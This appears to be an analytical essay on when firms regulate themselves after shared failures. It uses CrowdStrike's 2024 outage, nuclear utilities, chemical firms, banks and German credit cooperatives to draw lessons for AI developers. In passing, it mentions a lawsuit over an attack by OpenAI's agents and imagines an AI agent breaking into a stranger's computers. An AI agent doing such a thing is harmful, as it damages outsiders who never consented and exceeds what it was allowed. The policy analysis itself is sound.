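The clearest recent example of a common-mode failure came from security software, not an AI model. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but staff had to repair many of the machines one by one. Airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters in many countries lost service. China, which relies more on its own software, had little disruption.

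The affected computers made up less than 1% of those running Windows, but they belonged to organisations that many others relied on. In a German survey of 331 affected companies, 62% had suffered directly, for example because their own computers stopped working, and 48% indirectly through suppliers, customers or partners, with some suffering in both ways, according to *Crowdstrike* (2024) by Bitkom, Germany's digital trade association. Almost half had to stop operating for a time, according to *CrowdStrike* (2024) by Bitkom and BSI, the government's information security office.

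Most American airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta did not. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500. Delta's software for assigning crews could not keep up with the changes, and the airline put its losses at more than $500 million. Southwest was not affected.

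Comparison with competitors may protect a firm that does about as badly as the rest, but it can expose one that does worse. The US government opened an investigation into Delta after other major airlines had returned to normal much faster, according to The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). AJC reports that the stated aim was to make sure Delta was following the law and taking care of its passengers. Airlines therefore had a reason to recover as quickly as their competitors, but not necessarily to avoid depending on the same supplier.

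The government closed the investigation without a penalty, and Delta thanked it for recognising "the catastrophic circumstances we faced as an industry". OpenAI made a similar argument when California sued it over an attack by its agents. Delta's argument may not be why the government closed the investigation, however. The same department also waived part of a fine that Southwest owed for a 2022 breakdown unrelated to CrowdStrike, so it may have become more lenient towards airlines in general.

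Delta blamed CrowdStrike, the two companies sued each other, and passengers sued both. The public had an obvious culprit outside the airline industry, and airlines faced no general backlash like the one that costs 150 in the example. Without that cost, even a joint rule saves each firm only 1 a year and costs 2. Firms that share a supplier may therefore have less reason to cooperate than firms that share a reputation, because they can blame the supplier.

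Insurance covered little of the damage. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies other than Microsoft lost about $5.4 billion, of which insurers would pay 10 to 20%. Even insured firms could not be sure of being paid. United's cyber insurer has told a court that it owes the airline nothing because others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

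### Who changed their practice

Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024) reports that 66% of the German companies had written or revised an emergency plan or intended to. This counts against the idea that firms neglect precautions whenever everyone fails together, although writing a plan costs much less than keeping spare staff. The survey took place within two months of the outage, and some companies may not have followed through on their intentions. Of the companies that already had a plan, 64% said it worked fairly or very well, 14% said it worked badly or not at all, and most of the others had not used theirs.

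Far fewer companies changed their supplier. About one in ten had dropped their security vendor or planned to, according to Slashdot's *1 In 10 Orgs Dumping Their Security Vendors After CrowdStrike Outage* (2024). More than half of the CrowdStrike customers surveyed wanted to install updates more often. That would have made this outage worse, but it may still be sensible, because out-of-date software leaves a company open to attack.

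CrowdStrike also changed its own practice, which had given customers no way to delay this kind of update. In a review published within a week of the outage, it promised to test updates more thoroughly, release them in stages and let customers choose when to install them. These changes probably did more to prevent another such outage than anything an individual customer could do, because a fault in a staged update hits a few firms before it can reach the rest.

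A supplier can often reduce a shared risk more cheaply than its customers can. In the example, halving the model's chance of failure would save the twenty firms a combined 25 a year. Together they could pay the supplier up to that amount to do it, but a firm acting alone would pay no more than the 1.25 it would save. The supplier may not do it unprompted, because its contracts can limit what it owes customers after a failure. CrowdStrike's standard terms, for example, limited its liability to the fees a customer had paid. Firms that rely on the same AI model might therefore do better to bargain jointly with its developer than to inspect one another, if antitrust law allows it.

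A regulator can also impose the joint rule that firms would not agree on themselves. Before the CrowdStrike outage, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had already given financial firms until March 2025 to make sure they could deliver important services in "severe but plausible" conditions, according to the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the FCA found the outage had done minimal harm to consumers. The rule may have helped, but the FCA did not compare these firms with similar firms that the rule didn't cover.

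The FCA also advised firms to test updates before installing them and to release them to one group of users at a time, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes lessons for operational resilience post-CrowdStrike*. It has since cited outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as events firms should prepare for, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.

A faulty AI model could be harder to deal with than a crashed computer. Airline staff knew at once that their screens had gone blank, but a model that wrongly rejects insurance claims may keep running for months before anyone notices. Backup staff can't help until then, and comparing results with a competitor won't reveal the fault if the competitor's model makes the same mistake. Firms would need people to check a sample of the model's decisions regularly, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

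## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five industries on how losses spread, how firms policed each other and whether harm fell.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil | New York banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far losses spread | To other US utilities, especially those with reactors | To firms in the same line of business, mainly in the late 1980s | To every company drilling in deep water in the Gulf | To sound banks, within days | Unclear, and apparently small by November 2026 |
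| Number and similarity of firms | 26 utilities in 2010, with similar reactors | About 180 association members of many kinds, and many firms outside | Global companies, small producers and contractors | 52 members at first, but most firms were outside by 1907 | A handful, with similar models |
| Same customers? | Mostly not in 1979 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How measurable safety is | Shutdowns are easy to count, but the risk of a meltdown is not | Emissions are public, but major accidents are rare | Injuries are easy to count, but blowouts are rare | Examiners could count cash but had to judge loans | No settled method |
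| Who inspects | INPO staff and other utilities' employees | Nobody at first, outside auditors from 2005 | Outside auditors, sometimes the regulator | A committee of rival bank presidents | Outside evaluators at some companies |
| Main sanction | Peer criticism, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, apparently never used | None from the Center, but the regulator can act | Expulsion and loss of emergency loans | None yet |
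| What the state threatened | Stricter regulation, which followed | Stricter law, some of which followed | Stricter law, which followed within six months | Little | Little, though the White House asked for common standards |
| Did harm fall? | Yes, but INPO's share is unknown | Accidents perhaps, pollution no | Unproven | Members failed less often until too many firms were outside | Too early to tell |

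Five cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, because too many vary at once. But comparing two industries can still test a particular explanation.

Competition makes firms less willing to let rivals inspect them, but they may still agree to it if a rival's failure would hurt them enough. A utility with a local monopoly lost no customers by showing its weaknesses to another utility, whereas an AI developer might. New York's banks competed for the same depositors, yet they let rival presidents read their books because one member's failure could quickly hurt the rest. AI developers have a lot to keep secret from each other and, so far, have lost little from each other's failures.

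### Is fear of new law enough?

A sceptic could explain most of the table by regulatory threat instead of shared reputation. On this view, firms regulate themselves to avoid costly new laws, and public anger matters only because it moves politicians to act.

In the model Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) present in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, consumers who want a law must first pay to organise and lobby for it. Firms can discourage them by improving voluntarily, which leaves consumers with less to gain from a campaign.

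An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose pollution does 100 of harm to consumers, a law would cut that to 40, and campaigning for the law would cost them 30. The law would gain them 60, more than the campaign costs, so they campaign. If the firms first cut the harm to 69, the law would gain consumers only 29, so they don't campaign. They then bear 69 of harm, slightly less than the 70 they would have borne in harm and campaign costs with the law. The firms have made only about half the reduction the law would have required, and anyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign is worse off.

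Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. This fits the sceptic's view, but members of these groups may also boycott or protest against polluters, so the result is also consistent with firms protecting their reputations.

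The two explanations overlap because one firm's accident can lead to new laws for every firm. The threat of new laws also doesn't solve the free-rider problem, since each firm would prefer that its competitors make the improvements needed to prevent them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from industries that faced one kind of pressure without much of the other.

Two industries failed to regulate themselves despite government threats. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the British government, describes the companies that lease pubs to tenants. After complaints that these companies were taking advantage of their tenants, the government encouraged them to reform and then set a deadline, which they missed. The government gave them another chance, but they again made no progress, and statutory rules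 followed in 2016. Bad publicity may have had little effect on their sales because they had mistreated tenants rather than drinkers. Meyer describes a similar failure in European intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and water. Firms believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, but it still did not have the effect that theory predicted.

Threats do seem to help start self-regulation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the threat of legislation made European industries willing to regulate themselves. McEntaggart and colleagues report that the study, which covered the PVC and paper industries, found that possible government action affected the strictness of the rules more than damaging publicity did. But once the industries had avoided legislation, governments put only weak pressure on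 them to keep their promises, and their performance then depended on market incentives.

A voluntary programme can reduce the threat of regulation that led companies to create it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Most accounts of self-regulation count full membership as a success, but it may also be the best way for an industry with a weak programme to keep Congress from passing stricter law.

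Regular government inspection may do more than threats to make companies keep their voluntary commitments. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a study of American plants under the Clean Air Act, in which plants seemed to keep their commitments better under close surveillance, while explicit threats of regulation did not improve results. This fits Peach Bottom, where the NRC's presence gave INPO's criticism much of its force.

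Fear of regulation explains Responsible Care fairly well. Its members expected stricter rules and adopted a programme that required little measurable improvement. Fear of regulation explains INPO less well, because utilities kept paying for inspections after stricter rules arrived. They may have wanted to avoid still more rules, but they also risked losing their reactors. It explains the New York banks least well, since they began policing each other to survive runs, not to prevent a law.

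### Self-regulation without a state behind it

Even the banks relied partly on the state, because federal law set standards for many of them from 1863. Lenox cites older examples that come closer to self-regulation without the state. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean enforced a commercial code by shunning merchants who broke it. At the medieval Champagne fairs, judges appointed by the traders had cheats removed from the fairground.

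A modern example is the British Lion mark for eggs, which McEntaggart and colleagues date to 1998. Public concern about salmonella had reduced egg sales. Producers responded by requiring vaccination of hens, stricter hygiene and regular independent audits, and salmonella fell. The scheme now covers about 85% of British eggs. The government had publicised its concerns but apparently never explicitly threatened to regulate.

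In each of these cases, the people harmed either belonged to the industry or could punish it. A merchant who cheated hurt other merchants, a failing bank hurt other banks, and frightened shoppers stopped buying eggs. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant may never have bought anything from its owner, and so may have no business to withdraw. Self-regulation probably needs the state most when the harm falls on such outsiders, as it does when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

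### When unequal firms will accept one standard

German credit cooperatives, small banks that lent to their members, regulated themselves for a time without a law. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) describes two main groups, a mainly urban one led by Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch and an overwhelmingly rural one associated with Friedrich Wilhelm Raiffeisen. The urban group complained that the public saw all credit cooperatives as alike, so bad news about a rural one could hurt the urban ones.

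From the 1860s and 1870s, some groups made regular audits a condition of membership. They could impose this only on their own members, so Schulze-Delitzsch's group campaigned for a law that would cover everyone. The law, passed in 1889, required an audit every two years, usually by one of the cooperatives' private auditing associations. Each group still complained that the other's standards were too low, and they did not merge until the 1920s.

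Evans and Guinnane use a model to study when two such groups can share one standard. In the model, customers know which group a producer belongs to but discover quality only after buying. An auditor can make producers deliver high quality but cannot commit in advance to demanding it. Customers therefore believe in a standard only if keeping it serves the producers' interests.

The first result weakens firms' complaints about their competitors. If the two groups' costs of quality are unrelated and each group has its own auditor, customers learn nothing about one group from the other, so neither can damage the other's reputation. If the groups have the same costs, poor quality in one suggests that quality is expensive for both, so they share a reputation. Even then, sharing a reputation does not always lower quality, so Evans and Guinnane do not consider it a strong argument for common regulation.

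A common standard can still benefit both groups. Suppose every producer has four customers in each period. Two are new, one bought from the producer's own group in the previous period, and one bought from the other group. A good product is worth 10 to a customer and a bad one is worth nothing. Serving each of the first three customers costs 4, and serving the fourth costs nothing extra. Money received in the next period is worth 10% less than money received today.

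With separate auditors, high quality wins back one customer next time, which is worth 9 today, so a group will pay for quality only if it costs each producer 9 or less. With one auditor and customers who expect a common standard, high quality in both groups wins back two customers for each producer. Together these customers pay 20 and cost 4 to serve, and that gain of 16 next time is worth 14.4 today. So both groups will provide high quality if it costs them 14.4 or less on average.

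This works only if the groups are not too different. If high quality costs 20 in one group and 5 in the other, the average is 12.5, which is low enough. But the auditor could save 20 by letting quality fall in the expensive group, and would lose only 18 in later sales. Customers who know that costs can be this high won't believe in the common standard. They also won't believe in it if every customer costs the same to serve, because then high quality in one group doesn't make high quality more worthwhile in the other.

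In the versions Evans and Guinnane worked out, the group with higher expected costs gains more from a common standard, and a very small group gains more than a large one. But the small group has little influence over the standard, so it may have to meet one that is too expensive for it. New York's trust companies had a similar complaint about the clearing house's cash rule, and developers of open-weight models could have one about rules written by the largest AI companies.

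Each producer in the model is a local monopolist, so the model leaves out competition. It fits the utilities of 1979 better than it fits AI developers, who might use a common standard to weaken a competitor.

### What makes self-regulation effective

Researchers disagree about how far self-regulation can rely on shared values. Lenox thinks programmes should monitor their members and expel those that break the rules, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also prioritises direct sanctions.

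Gunningham and Rees (1997) were more optimistic about informal pressure. They argued that economists overlook how groups influence their members, and that writers on regulation had dismissed self-regulation too soon. One of their themes was "industrial morality", the idea that an industry can develop its own sense of right conduct. They also considered outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties, so they did not expect morality to be enough on its own. Gunningham had already suggested in his study of Responsible Care that most firms' willingness to comply may depend on coercing the minority who free-ride.

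Later research on Responsible Care favours Lenox, at least for pollution. INPO is harder to assign to either side because it has both a strong professional culture and real sanctions. According to McEntaggart and colleagues, Rees credited INPO's organisation and leadership and doubted that it needed its secrecy.

McEntaggart and colleagues cite Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), who found that self-regulation works best in an industry with a small number of similar, closely connected firms and some risk of outside regulation. AI developers fit this description better than chemical companies did, except that the risk of regulation was low in 2026. The AI industry's structure would make a pact easier to run but doesn't give developers a reason to form one.

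Outside auditors can only partly replace peers. Research reviewed by McEntaggart and colleagues found that auditors tend to be more lenient when the firm they audit pays them directly, when they face more competition, and when they have worked with the firm for a long time. An AI standards body could reduce all three problems by choosing and paying the auditors itself and changing them regularly.

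Transparency may also work best when someone with authority reads what companies publish. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a detailed study of the Toxics Release Inventory, the American database of factories' emissions, which concluded that publication had contributed to improvement. But the public showed little interest in the data, and regulators were the main users.

### Is nuclear power a good guide to AI?

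*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Much of this research concerns weapons, arms control and international inspection. In a newer group of studies, researchers look at domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power, and are fairly optimistic about adapting them to AI.

Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, which is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has yet settled the question as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

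Some of these objections matter much less for INPO than for arms control. INPO's inspectors do not have to find hidden reactors, because its members invite them in. Its members are companies, so they resemble AI developers more than the governments that built the bomb do. The objections about the speed of change and the disagreement about risk are more serious. INPO could spend years learning what a well-run reactor looks like, while an AI inspector may face a very different system the following year.

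Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, for example by showing what will not work. Local monopolies made INPO's inspections easier, and this difference is a warning for AI developers. But Hatz also reports warnings that the nuclear era happened only once, that nobody can know how it would have gone under other policies, and that its records may be biased.

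### Disasters that produced no joint body

The choice of cases creates another bias. Researchers studied four of the five industries partly because firms there had created joint bodies, and AI developers are at least planning to do so. These cases can show how such bodies work, but not how often a disaster leads firms to create one.

In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding countryside, and doctors put many thousands of people under long-term observation. The best-known result was a law, the Seveso Directive of 1982, which set common European Community rules for plants that could have major accidents. Responsible Care began in Canada nine years after the leak, and only after Bhopal. Gunningham also mentions 17 potentially catastrophic American accidents between 1964 and 1989, with releases estimated to exceed Bhopal's in volume and toxicity. American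 chemical companies had no common programme for most of that period.

Firms that share a reputation may also act against each other. Evans and Guinnane describe American building and loan associations, local savings institutions of the nineteenth century. Competitors called "nationals" offered similar contracts over much larger areas, and the local associations feared that trouble at the nationals would hurt their own business. They lobbied states to exclude the nationals by law, with some success.

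A fairer test would start with a list of serious accidents in many industries and record what competitors did after each one, if anything. Without such a list, we cannot tell whether INPO's founding was a typical response to a disaster or a rare one.
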